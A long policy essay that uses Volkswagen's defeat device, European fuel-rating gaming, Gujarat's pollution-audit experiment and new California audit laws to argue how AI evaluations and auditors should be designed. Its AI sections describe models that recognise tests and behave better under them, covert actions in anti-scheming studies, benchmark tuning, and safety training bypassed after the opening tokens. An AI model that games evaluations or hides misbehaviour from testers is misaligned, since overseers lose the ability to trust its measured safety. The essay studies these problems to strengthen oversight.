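The engineers also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. The road tests began with the engine warm, so a cold start could not explain these results. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. The BMW's result on hills also shows that a gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove cheating, because hard driving can overwhelm emission controls that were not designed to cheat.

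That ambiguity let Volkswagen stall for more than a year, while its employees offered regulators false technical explanations and software "fixes". The California Air Resources Board ran its own tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models, which would have kept them off the market. In August 2015 an employee ignored the script his supervisors had approved and told California officials that the cars treated emissions differently on the road than in tests. The EPA made the violation public a month later.

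So the road test raised the suspicion, but it took the threat to block sales to get the explanation.

### Why cheating looked profitable

Cheating pays when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. To Volkswagen, the chance of detection must have looked small, because regulators used a published test and the software was built to pass it. In a 2016 defence against a shareholder lawsuit, the company said it had also expected fines only in the tens of millions or the low hundreds of millions. The largest earlier US fine was $100 million for about 1.1 million vehicles, or roughly $91 per car.

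At $91 per car, the fine for 590,000 cars would have been about $54 million. The value of cheating to Volkswagen is not public, but if it was $500 per car, counting cheaper parts and extra sales, cheating would have been profitable even if Volkswagen had been certain of getting caught.

The actual bill was far larger. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and their pollution. The total is $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car. At that cost, a 2 percent chance of detection would have made a $500 gain per car unprofitable. The engine at the centre of the scandal was in roughly eleven million vehicles worldwide, according to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2024*. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers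 guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that the company estimates the total cost at more than €30 billion.

Volkswagen's account of what it expected is self-serving, since its defence depended on showing that nobody had foreseen a loss large enough to matter to shareholders. The statement of facts complicates that account by showing that staff briefed a supervisor in April 2014 on the possible fines per vehicle, which were substantial. Even so, I think that a penalty deters only if the people deciding expect it, and that companies judge what to expect partly from past cases. AI developers have almost no past cases to go on.

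The managers also had their own prospects to consider, which differed from the company's. A German court convicted four former managers in May 2025, nearly ten years after the scandal broke. Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025) reports that the longest sentence was four and a half years, two of the four sentences were suspended, and all could be appealed.

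### Europe's gap, without a defeat device

Carmakers can game a laboratory test without secret software. According to the Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel-consumption rating before 2007. The EU then announced a limit on average carbon dioxide emissions, and national taxes began to reward low ratings. In their paper of the same name, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared official ratings with fuel use on the road and found a large rise in gaming.

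Reynaert told Lubes'n'Greases, a trade magazine, that the gap was about 10 percent in 2004 and later reached about 40 percent, across every manufacturer in the data. The old test gave companies a lot of leeway in how they prepared the car and ran the procedure. Each choice might be legal, but together they could produce a rating that no driver would match.

A gap that size can cancel out the apparent progress. Suppose a car's official rating falls from 160 grams of carbon dioxide per km to 130, while the gap grows from 10 to 40 percent. Emissions on the road rise from 176 grams per km to 182, even though the rating has improved by 19 percent.

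Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers gained from the gaming on balance, even when the ratings fooled them. Gaming is cheaper than better technology, and manufacturers passed on enough of the saving in lower prices to outweigh the harm to buyers from bad information. This weakens the case for relying on customers to police a test, because the extra carbon dioxide mostly harmed other people.

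*Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021) found that manufacturers cut their emissions ratings by 14 percent through a mixture of new technology and gaming the test, and that the EU standard did not make society better off. Reynaert estimates that the standard would have done so if the test had been closer to real driving, although cars would have cost more and manufacturers would have earned less.

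Europe has since moved part of its testing onto the road. Work on this began before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) assembled road data on 15 diesel cars, and most of the European data came from members of the group drafting the new rules. From September 2017, new diesel models had to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test. At first they could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road. The EU later tightened this to about 1.5 times, so a car that emitted 15 times the limit would fail under either rule.

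The road test also applies only under certain conditions, such as a set range of temperatures, and carmakers have tuned engines to temperature before. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software on some older diesels was a defeat device because it kept the emissions controls fully working only between 15 and 33°C. The NOx road test also doesn't solve the carbon dioxide problem. New cars in the EU now record their own fuel consumption, and in 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the newer laboratory test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them less often than was assumed in the test. The gap for petrol and diesel cars is smaller than it was, and regulators can now measure it without relying on university researchers.

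### Tuning to a known benchmark

The closest AI counterpart to Europe's fuel ratings is a benchmark score that a developer has tuned its model to raise. Benchmarks are standard tests used to compare models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not safety, but developers value a high rank.

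Singh and colleagues found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Publishing only the best score inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because scores depend partly on luck. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points either way (one standard deviation), the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average.

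Developers also gain from having the Arena's data. The researchers trained the same model with and without it, and the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts was 49.9 percent with the data and 23.5 percent without. The data did not improve its score on a standard exam of general knowledge. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The training result is harder to dismiss than the claims about favourable treatment, because it compares models trained by the same team.

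Meta also supplied the clearest case of a released product that differed from the tested one. The Llama 4 version that ranked near the top of the Arena in April 2025 was tuned for conversation. The version that Meta released to the public ranked far lower once the Arena tested it. Meta had labelled the first version as experimental, so this was not a hidden defeat device, but anyone who chose the public model because of that rank was relying on a test of a different version.

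### Safety in the first few words

A model can also pass a safety test even if its safety training changed very little. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that training models to refuse harmful requests had mostly altered the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of their answers. A model that began with a refusal usually kept refusing. If something got it past the opening without a refusal, it often continued much as a model without that training would.

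This can happen without anyone tuning a model to a test. Starting an answer with an apology is an easy way for a model to satisfy its training, and a test made up of direct harmful questions gives the same score to shallow and deep safety. As a remedy, the researchers trained models on examples where an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, which made the models harder to attack.

These were models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since added other protections. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check both the request and the answer as it is generated, so the protection does not depend on the answer's opening words. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also required 23.7 percent more computing, though a later version reduced that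 sharply. But a developer whose regulator only asked direct questions would have had no reason to use the extra computing, because the model would have passed without the classifiers.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is closer to Volkswagen's software in its effect but further from it in its cause. Volkswagen's engineers wrote a detector on purpose, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests during training, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing and because test scenarios often look artificial. If training rewards the model for behaving well in artificial scenarios, it may learn to behave well when a situation looks artificial.

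OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported the best-known evidence in September 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from the user or quietly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

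The researchers could not rule out that the models' awareness of being tested explained part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if it included recognition of a test and more if it did not.

A simple calculation shows how far this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real cases but only 0.5 percent of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured rate is

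0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

If a new version recognises 99 percent of tests, the measured rate falls by more than half, to about 0.6 percent, even though the model behaves just as badly in use.

Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

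Recent system cards treat this as a practical problem. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 percent of conversations in an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an outside tester, Apollo Research, found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

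Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. The count would also be a poor target, because a developer could lower it by training the model to stop mentioning tests. The model might still recognise them, and testers would then lose the warning.

### What a test needs in order to reward depth

Volkswagen could cheat because the test was public, approval depended on laboratory results, and nobody expected a large penalty for the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Each of these conditions suggests a remedy for AI, although none of the remedies works alone.

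Testers can keep their questions unpublished and change them for each release. A developer cannot build a filter for questions it has never seen, so real safety work becomes the easier way to pass. But the questions do not stay secret for long if the tester sends them to the developer's own servers, where the developer can keep a copy. If an expert charges $300 to write and check each question, replacing a set of 500 costs $150,000 per release. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to spot a bad test. New questions do not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model may still detect a test from its style.

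A regulator can open an ordinary customer account and test the model that the public gets, along with its filters and instructions. That would catch a developer that submitted a special version for testing, as long as someone repeats the check when the model changes. Tests based on real use are better still. OpenAI described one way to build them in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (December 2025). Its researchers took past conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. Models were less likely to recognise these conversations as tests than they were to recognise artificial scenarios.

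Real conversations raise privacy problems and contain few examples of the worst cases. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a check of 10,000 will miss it about 90 percent of the time. A tester would need about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Replaying conversations is also harder when the model is an agent that can send emails or change files, because the tester has to simulate everything the agent might touch. Testers will have to rely heavily on artificial tests for very rare disasters, however good monitoring gets.

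Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 percent of dangerous requests, both in the test and in use. The developer can do real safety work that brings both figures down to 1 percent, or tune to the test so that the test figure falls to 0.1 percent while the figure in use stays at 2 percent. A penalty based only on the test result favours tuning. Basing the penalty only on the gap between the two figures discourages tuning, but a developer that does nothing has no gap and so avoids the penalty.

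A penalty on both the harm rate in use and the gap fixes this. At $1 million for each percentage point of either, doing nothing costs $2 million, tuning costs $3.9 million and real safety work costs $1 million. The penalty also does not require proof that anyone meant to cheat. This matters for evaluation awareness because there may be no email like the engineer's about cycle-beating.

The charge needs to allow for some honest differences between test and use, as Europe's multiple of 2.1 did, because users will always do things that testers did not think of. It also needs a trustworthy measurement of how the system behaves in use. Researchers at West Virginia University could drive a Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle without Volkswagen's help. An outsider can likewise open a chatbot account without the developer's help, but cannot see other customers' conversations or the developer's internal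 use of the model, because those records stay on the developer's servers.

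## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the choice of AI auditors

An outside auditor could examine the records on a developer's servers with the developer's permission. But developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may lose the next contract if they report bad news. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed who chose and paid the auditors at about half the plants. At those plants, auditors reported far more honestly and pollution fell.

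### How the old audits worked

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

The rules for auditors looked strict. Each team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

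Nobody involved thought the audit system worked. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but the average price was about 24,000, so auditors must often have skipped the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, and lost.

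### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
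- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took each pollutant, subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings (a measure of how widely they vary). They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, and then combined them:

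score = (water average + air average) / 2

An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings scored zero, and one who reported pollution one standard deviation too low scored −1. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the regulator did not get the results. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

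### Fewer false reports

The clearest example is airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit, but 59 percent were above it in the repeat readings. The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
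|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| Reformed system | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Some plants that auditors reported as just under the pollution limit were much cleaner than that. An auditor who was only hiding violations would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting a narrow pass by default was cheaper than taking a measurement.

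Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining cluster of particle readings shows.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it worked under the reform, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

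### Less pollution, but little more compliance

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the gap shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

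The share of readings within the legal limit was 57 percent under the old system and about 3 points higher under the reform, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest plants, many of which probably remained over the limit.

The regulator's enforcement pattern explains this fairly well. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. Once auditors began telling the truth, the worst polluters therefore had a strong reason to clean up, while plants slightly over the limit had very little.

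Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they had to assume how much harm each unit of pollution does.

### What the experiment could not separate

Every plant under the reform got the whole package because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat readings or the bonus.

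Auditors' readings at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the bonus started at every reformed plant at once, so another change that year could have contributed to the jump. Auditors at plants under the old system became more accurate after a surprise repeat reading at one of their clients.

The parts of the reform also probably depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business, even if someone occasionally repeats the readings. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part of the reform might not get the same result.

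The experiment lasted only two years, so it also can't show whether the engineering colleges would eventually have colluded with the auditors they checked.

### California's laws on AI auditors

California's Governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, began as a bill to limit developers' liability. Under the earlier version, a developer could earn a shield from tort lawsuits by meeting standards set by a private organisation that the state's Attorney General had accredited, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. (That essay came out in August and describes the bill as having failed. Newsom signed a different version a few weeks later.)

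Under the signed law, the state approves independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with the expertise to assess AI systems or developers. Using one is voluntary. A press release from the California Senate says the law takes effect on 1 January. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The firm says the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's favour.

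Developers have a much stronger financial incentive to do safety work if a certificate only counts as evidence in their favor than if it shields them from liability. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages over a model, and $40 million of safety work would cut this to $20 million. Without a certificate, the work is worth doing because it saves $80 million in damages. If a $2 million certificate removes all liability, the developer has no financial reason to do the work unless the verifier insists on it. If the certificate only reduces expected damages by a tenth, to $90 million, the safety work would save $72 million and still be worth doing.

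An audit could also hurt a developer in court. If the report lists a serious flaw that the developer never fixed, and the flaw harms someone, the victim's lawyers will want to show the report to the jury. This risk gives a developer a reason to fix what an audit finds. But because the audit is voluntary, the risk also gives the developer a reason not to commission one, or to keep its scope narrow.

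The other law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who audits AI for compliance with California law. From 1 January 2029, nobody in the state may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a job where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and the state can remove them from the register for violations.

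These are sensible rules, but Gujarat's old system also had qualification requirements, limits on repeat business and the threat of removal. Neither California law takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. SB 813 requires IVOs to disclose funding that bears on their independence, which will help outsiders spot a conflict of interest but won't remove it.

### The September order and the November recommendations

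Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the state to implement them sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and until 1 December 2027 to set up the register of auditors and begin using it. It also required the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on whether the state should go further. The agency had to consider several ideas, including placing verifiers inside developers' laboratories, having them check the documents developers must already file, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models.

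Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor's press release, reprinted by Random Length News. The state would license verifiers and could revoke their licences. It would also consider assigning evaluations to verifiers, so that developers no longer hired their own, CalMatters reported. Verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

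State assignment of auditors would add the part of the Gujarat reform that California's laws lack. The recommendations are less clear about who would pay the auditors. One of them would help fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, so developers would apparently still pay. That could still work if the state picks the auditor and sets the fee, because the developer couldn't use the payment to bargain. But if the developer and auditor still negotiate the fee, the developer can offer less than a thorough audit costs, and the state may end up with superficial audits.

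The Gujarat results also depended on what the regulator did with honest reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities at about 10 percent of the plants. SB 53's penalties, by contrast, would do little to deter a frontier developer. The panel also recommended a power to order an immediate shutdown, but only for an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. A developer whose auditor found an ordinary but serious weakness would still face only a modest penalty, unless the legislature created an intermediate one.

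None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as CalMatters quoted it, did not mention who should choose the auditors.

### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

Connecticut's AI law, passed in spring 2026, created a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification by an IVO will help a company in court but won't shield it completely. In July, members of both parties in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Developers would typically choose and pay their IVOs under both measures, according to AI Frontiers.

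In December the White House said the companies behind its voluntary Accord had pledged to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the statement.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | What does the auditor check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The plant | The plant | Pollution leaving the plant |
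| Gujarat after the reform | The researchers, by lottery | A central pool | Pollution leaving the plant, with a fifth of readings repeated |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | Risks from AI systems under SB 813, and compliance with state law under AB 1405 |
| California's November recommendations | Possibly the state | Apparently the developer | State safety standards, at every stage of a model's life |
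| Connecticut's pilot | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | The developer | Whether the developer qualifies for a certificate |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer's management of risk, with reports to federal overseers |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The safety of its models and its controls over them |

Unlike California's current laws, the FRONTIER Act would not let the largest developers decline an audit. But compulsory audits can still be lenient, as they were in Gujarat, where a plant that failed to file one risked closure. Making audits compulsory can even increase demand for cheap, lenient ones, because it brings in the companies that least want scrutiny.

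### The case for competing private regulators

Some supporters of private verification see competition between verifiers as its main advantage. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome and licenses private regulators to achieve it, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators choose their own methods and compete for business, while the government monitors the results and can withdraw a licence. The policy writer Dean Ball favours a version he calls private governance, which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned his version into model legislation and backed SB 813.

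The best argument for using private verifiers is that legislators lack the knowledge to write good tests and can't revise them fast enough, while verifiers can hire specialists and change their methods quickly. Several verifiers can also try different methods at once, which is useful when nobody knows which works best.

One objection to letting developers choose their verifiers is that they will pick lenient ones. If one verifier takes six weeks and often finds problems, and another takes one week and rarely does, a developer in a hurry will prefer the second. The first may then have to lower its standards to stay in business. This seems to be roughly what happened in Gujarat, where the price of an audit fell below the cost of doing one. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors.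 Their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

Reputation might limit the problem. Customers and insurers could learn which certificates are reliable, and developers might then pay extra for a strict verifier. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But reputation was plainly not enough to make auditors report honestly under the old system.

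Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to remove lenient regulators. This works best when bad oversight soon produces visible harm, which it may not do for catastrophes. Suppose the developers under a lenient regulator have a 1 in 200 chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a strict one have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of no disasters in ten years is 95 percent under the lenient regulator and 99 percent under the strict one. A government that judged the regulators by disasters alone would usually see no difference.

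State assignment of verifiers could preserve much of the benefit of competition. Verifiers could still compete on their methods for a licence and a larger share of the work, but they would have to impress the state rather than developers. A developer that didn't know which verifier it would get would have to prepare for all their tests, so it would gain less from tuning its model to one. Hadfield, a leading supporter of regulatory markets, was one of the experts who advised on California's recommendations, a plan that would consider taking the choice of verifier away from developers.

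AI Frontiers instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk.

### How to pay a private regulator

Whoever assigns the work also has to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model from evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whatever strategies are most successful, to compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. Under "vigilant" incentives, the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

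Bova and colleagues warn that the bounty can fail because developers adapt to their regulator. Suppose a careful audit costs $2 million more than a careless one, and the government pays a $5 million bounty. Developers soon learn which regulators are careful, behave well under those, and cut corners under the others. Neither kind of regulator then catches anyone, but the careful one has spent $2 million more. Careful regulators will tend to give up or go out of business, although they were the ones making developers behave.

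Under vigilant incentives, the careful regulator collects $5 million and keeps $3 million after its extra costs. The careless regulator collects $5 million unless the government discovers what it missed. If that happens half the time, the careless regulator averages $2.5 million, so being careful pays slightly better. With a $5 million payment, the government has to catch careless regulators more than 40 percent of the time to make being careful more profitable. If it could catch them only 20 percent of the time, it would have to offer more than $10 million.

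The better payment scheme still needs someone to check the regulator's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The nearest AI equivalent is a second evaluator that repeats a random sample of the first one's tests without warning. Its results are harder to interpret than a repeat reading of wastewater, because two competent evaluators may disagree about how to get a dangerous answer out of a model. They may also agree and both be wrong if they use the same flawed method.

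Another option is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying a monitor secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. Polluting a river for this purpose would be irresponsible, but a government laboratory could train a hidden flaw into a copy of a model and give it to a verifier as if it were an ordinary job. A verifier that missed the flaw would lose part of its fee. The method would work only if verifiers couldn't tell planted flaws from natural ones, and they might learn to look for the kinds of flaw that governments tend to plant.

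### Checking the paperwork or checking the model

An honest AI auditor can still reveal little about safety, depending on the question it has to answer. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every new model on 200 biology questions and to withhold any model that answers more than 80 percent correctly. An auditor checking adherence to the framework confirms that the developer ran the test, that the model scored 74 percent, and that the right executive signed the form, so the developer passes. An auditor checking safety asks whether the test measures the danger. The same model might score 91 percent with better instructions and a search tool, or it might be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work that the questions don't cover.

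Adherence to a developer's own framework is much easier to audit. The auditor needs documents, interviews and a clear promise to compare them with, and two auditors should usually reach the same answer. These audits are useful because they catch developers that skip tests they promised to run. But a developer that promised to test only "where appropriate" will seldom fail.

AB 1405 mainly concerns compliance. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes and systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, and auditors must report whether the developer followed its internal safety standards. Licensed accountants automatically count as meeting some of the bill's requirements. SB 813 focuses more on safety, because a verifier must show that it can assess AI risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. But the state must also let companies reuse work done for similar requirements.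 Mondaq's examples include audits under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Reusing this work saves money, but a certificate for good management gives little information about whether a particular model is dangerous.

The difference also limits what the Gujarat experiment can show about AI. The auditors there measured pollution itself, so once they reported honestly, the regulator had a close measure of the harm it cared about. If California copied the whole Gujarat reform but had auditors check only adherence, it would get honest reports about a proxy for harm.

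November's recommendations would narrow this gap by having the state set standards and verifiers turn them into tests. The quality of the result would then depend on those tests and on what the verifiers could see.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An auditor of safety needs far more access than an auditor of paperwork. An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can't see what the developer's monitoring systems have flagged, or whether a worrying behaviour appeared during training and then disappeared from view. Checking these things requires embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months.

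In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, as NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reported. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see some unreleased models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of how OpenAI intervened.
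- METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are being trained. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

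This is much better access than evaluators usually get. Depending on the job, they may see source code, versions of a model saved at different points in training, and internal monitoring systems, and they can talk to the engineers responsible. An evaluator who stays for months is also harder to prepare for than one who comes for a day. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls just for the visit.

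OpenAI still chose the evaluators, and it controls what they see. Goodfire is closer to a consultant helping with the work than an auditor judging it. The others have more independent assignments, but they also need the company's cooperation to continue. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not remove this pressure, because developers could still deny them the access they need to do their job.

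Auditors on long stays may also grow too close to the developer. Duflo and colleagues discuss earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since the same firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An auditor who has lunch with OpenAI's engineers every day for six months may find it harder to write that their safeguards don't work.

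Frequent rotation would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has a lot to learn about a client. Another safeguard is to have two evaluators examine overlapping questions. OpenAI's arrangement already does this to some extent, because Apollo and METR will both look at whether its monitoring works. If one finds a serious gap that the other missed, people will ask why.

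Public funding could make evaluators less dependent on their clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could serve the same purpose as the pool of money in Gujarat. Evaluators would need a law to guarantee their access. If a developer had to admit whichever licensed verifier the state sent, and the verifier had to give the state its unredacted findings, the developer could no longer end an awkward investigation by declining to renew an agreement.

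## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that became paperwork

Even when an evaluator has full access to a developer's systems, the developer carries on unless the evaluator finds a danger. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer instead. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Where a regulator requires one, the operator may not proceed until it has made a convincing argument, so the operator bears any losses from delay.

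How well this works depends on the reviewer. Suppose a developer loses $5 million for each day it waits, and its engineers know of a flaw that would take 20 days to fix. Fixing it now costs $100 million. If the developer leaves the flaw out of its safety case and the reviewer finds it, the developer has to fix it and then wait another 30 days for a second review, for a total cost of $250 million. If the reviewer misses it, the developer loses nothing. A developer that cares only about delay will fix the flaw only if the reviewer has more than a 40 percent chance of finding it. A reviewer who doesn't read the document has no chance of finding it, and Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) had reviewers like that for its Nimrod patrol aircraft.

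### Piper Alpha and the North Sea

Britain made safety cases compulsory for its offshore industry in response to the explosions and fire that killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator prepare a safety case and submit it for acceptance to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace-safety regulator, whose guidance describes this as his central recommendation. The new rules set goals and left operators to show how they would meet them, whereas the older rules had mostly prescribed particular equipment and procedures.

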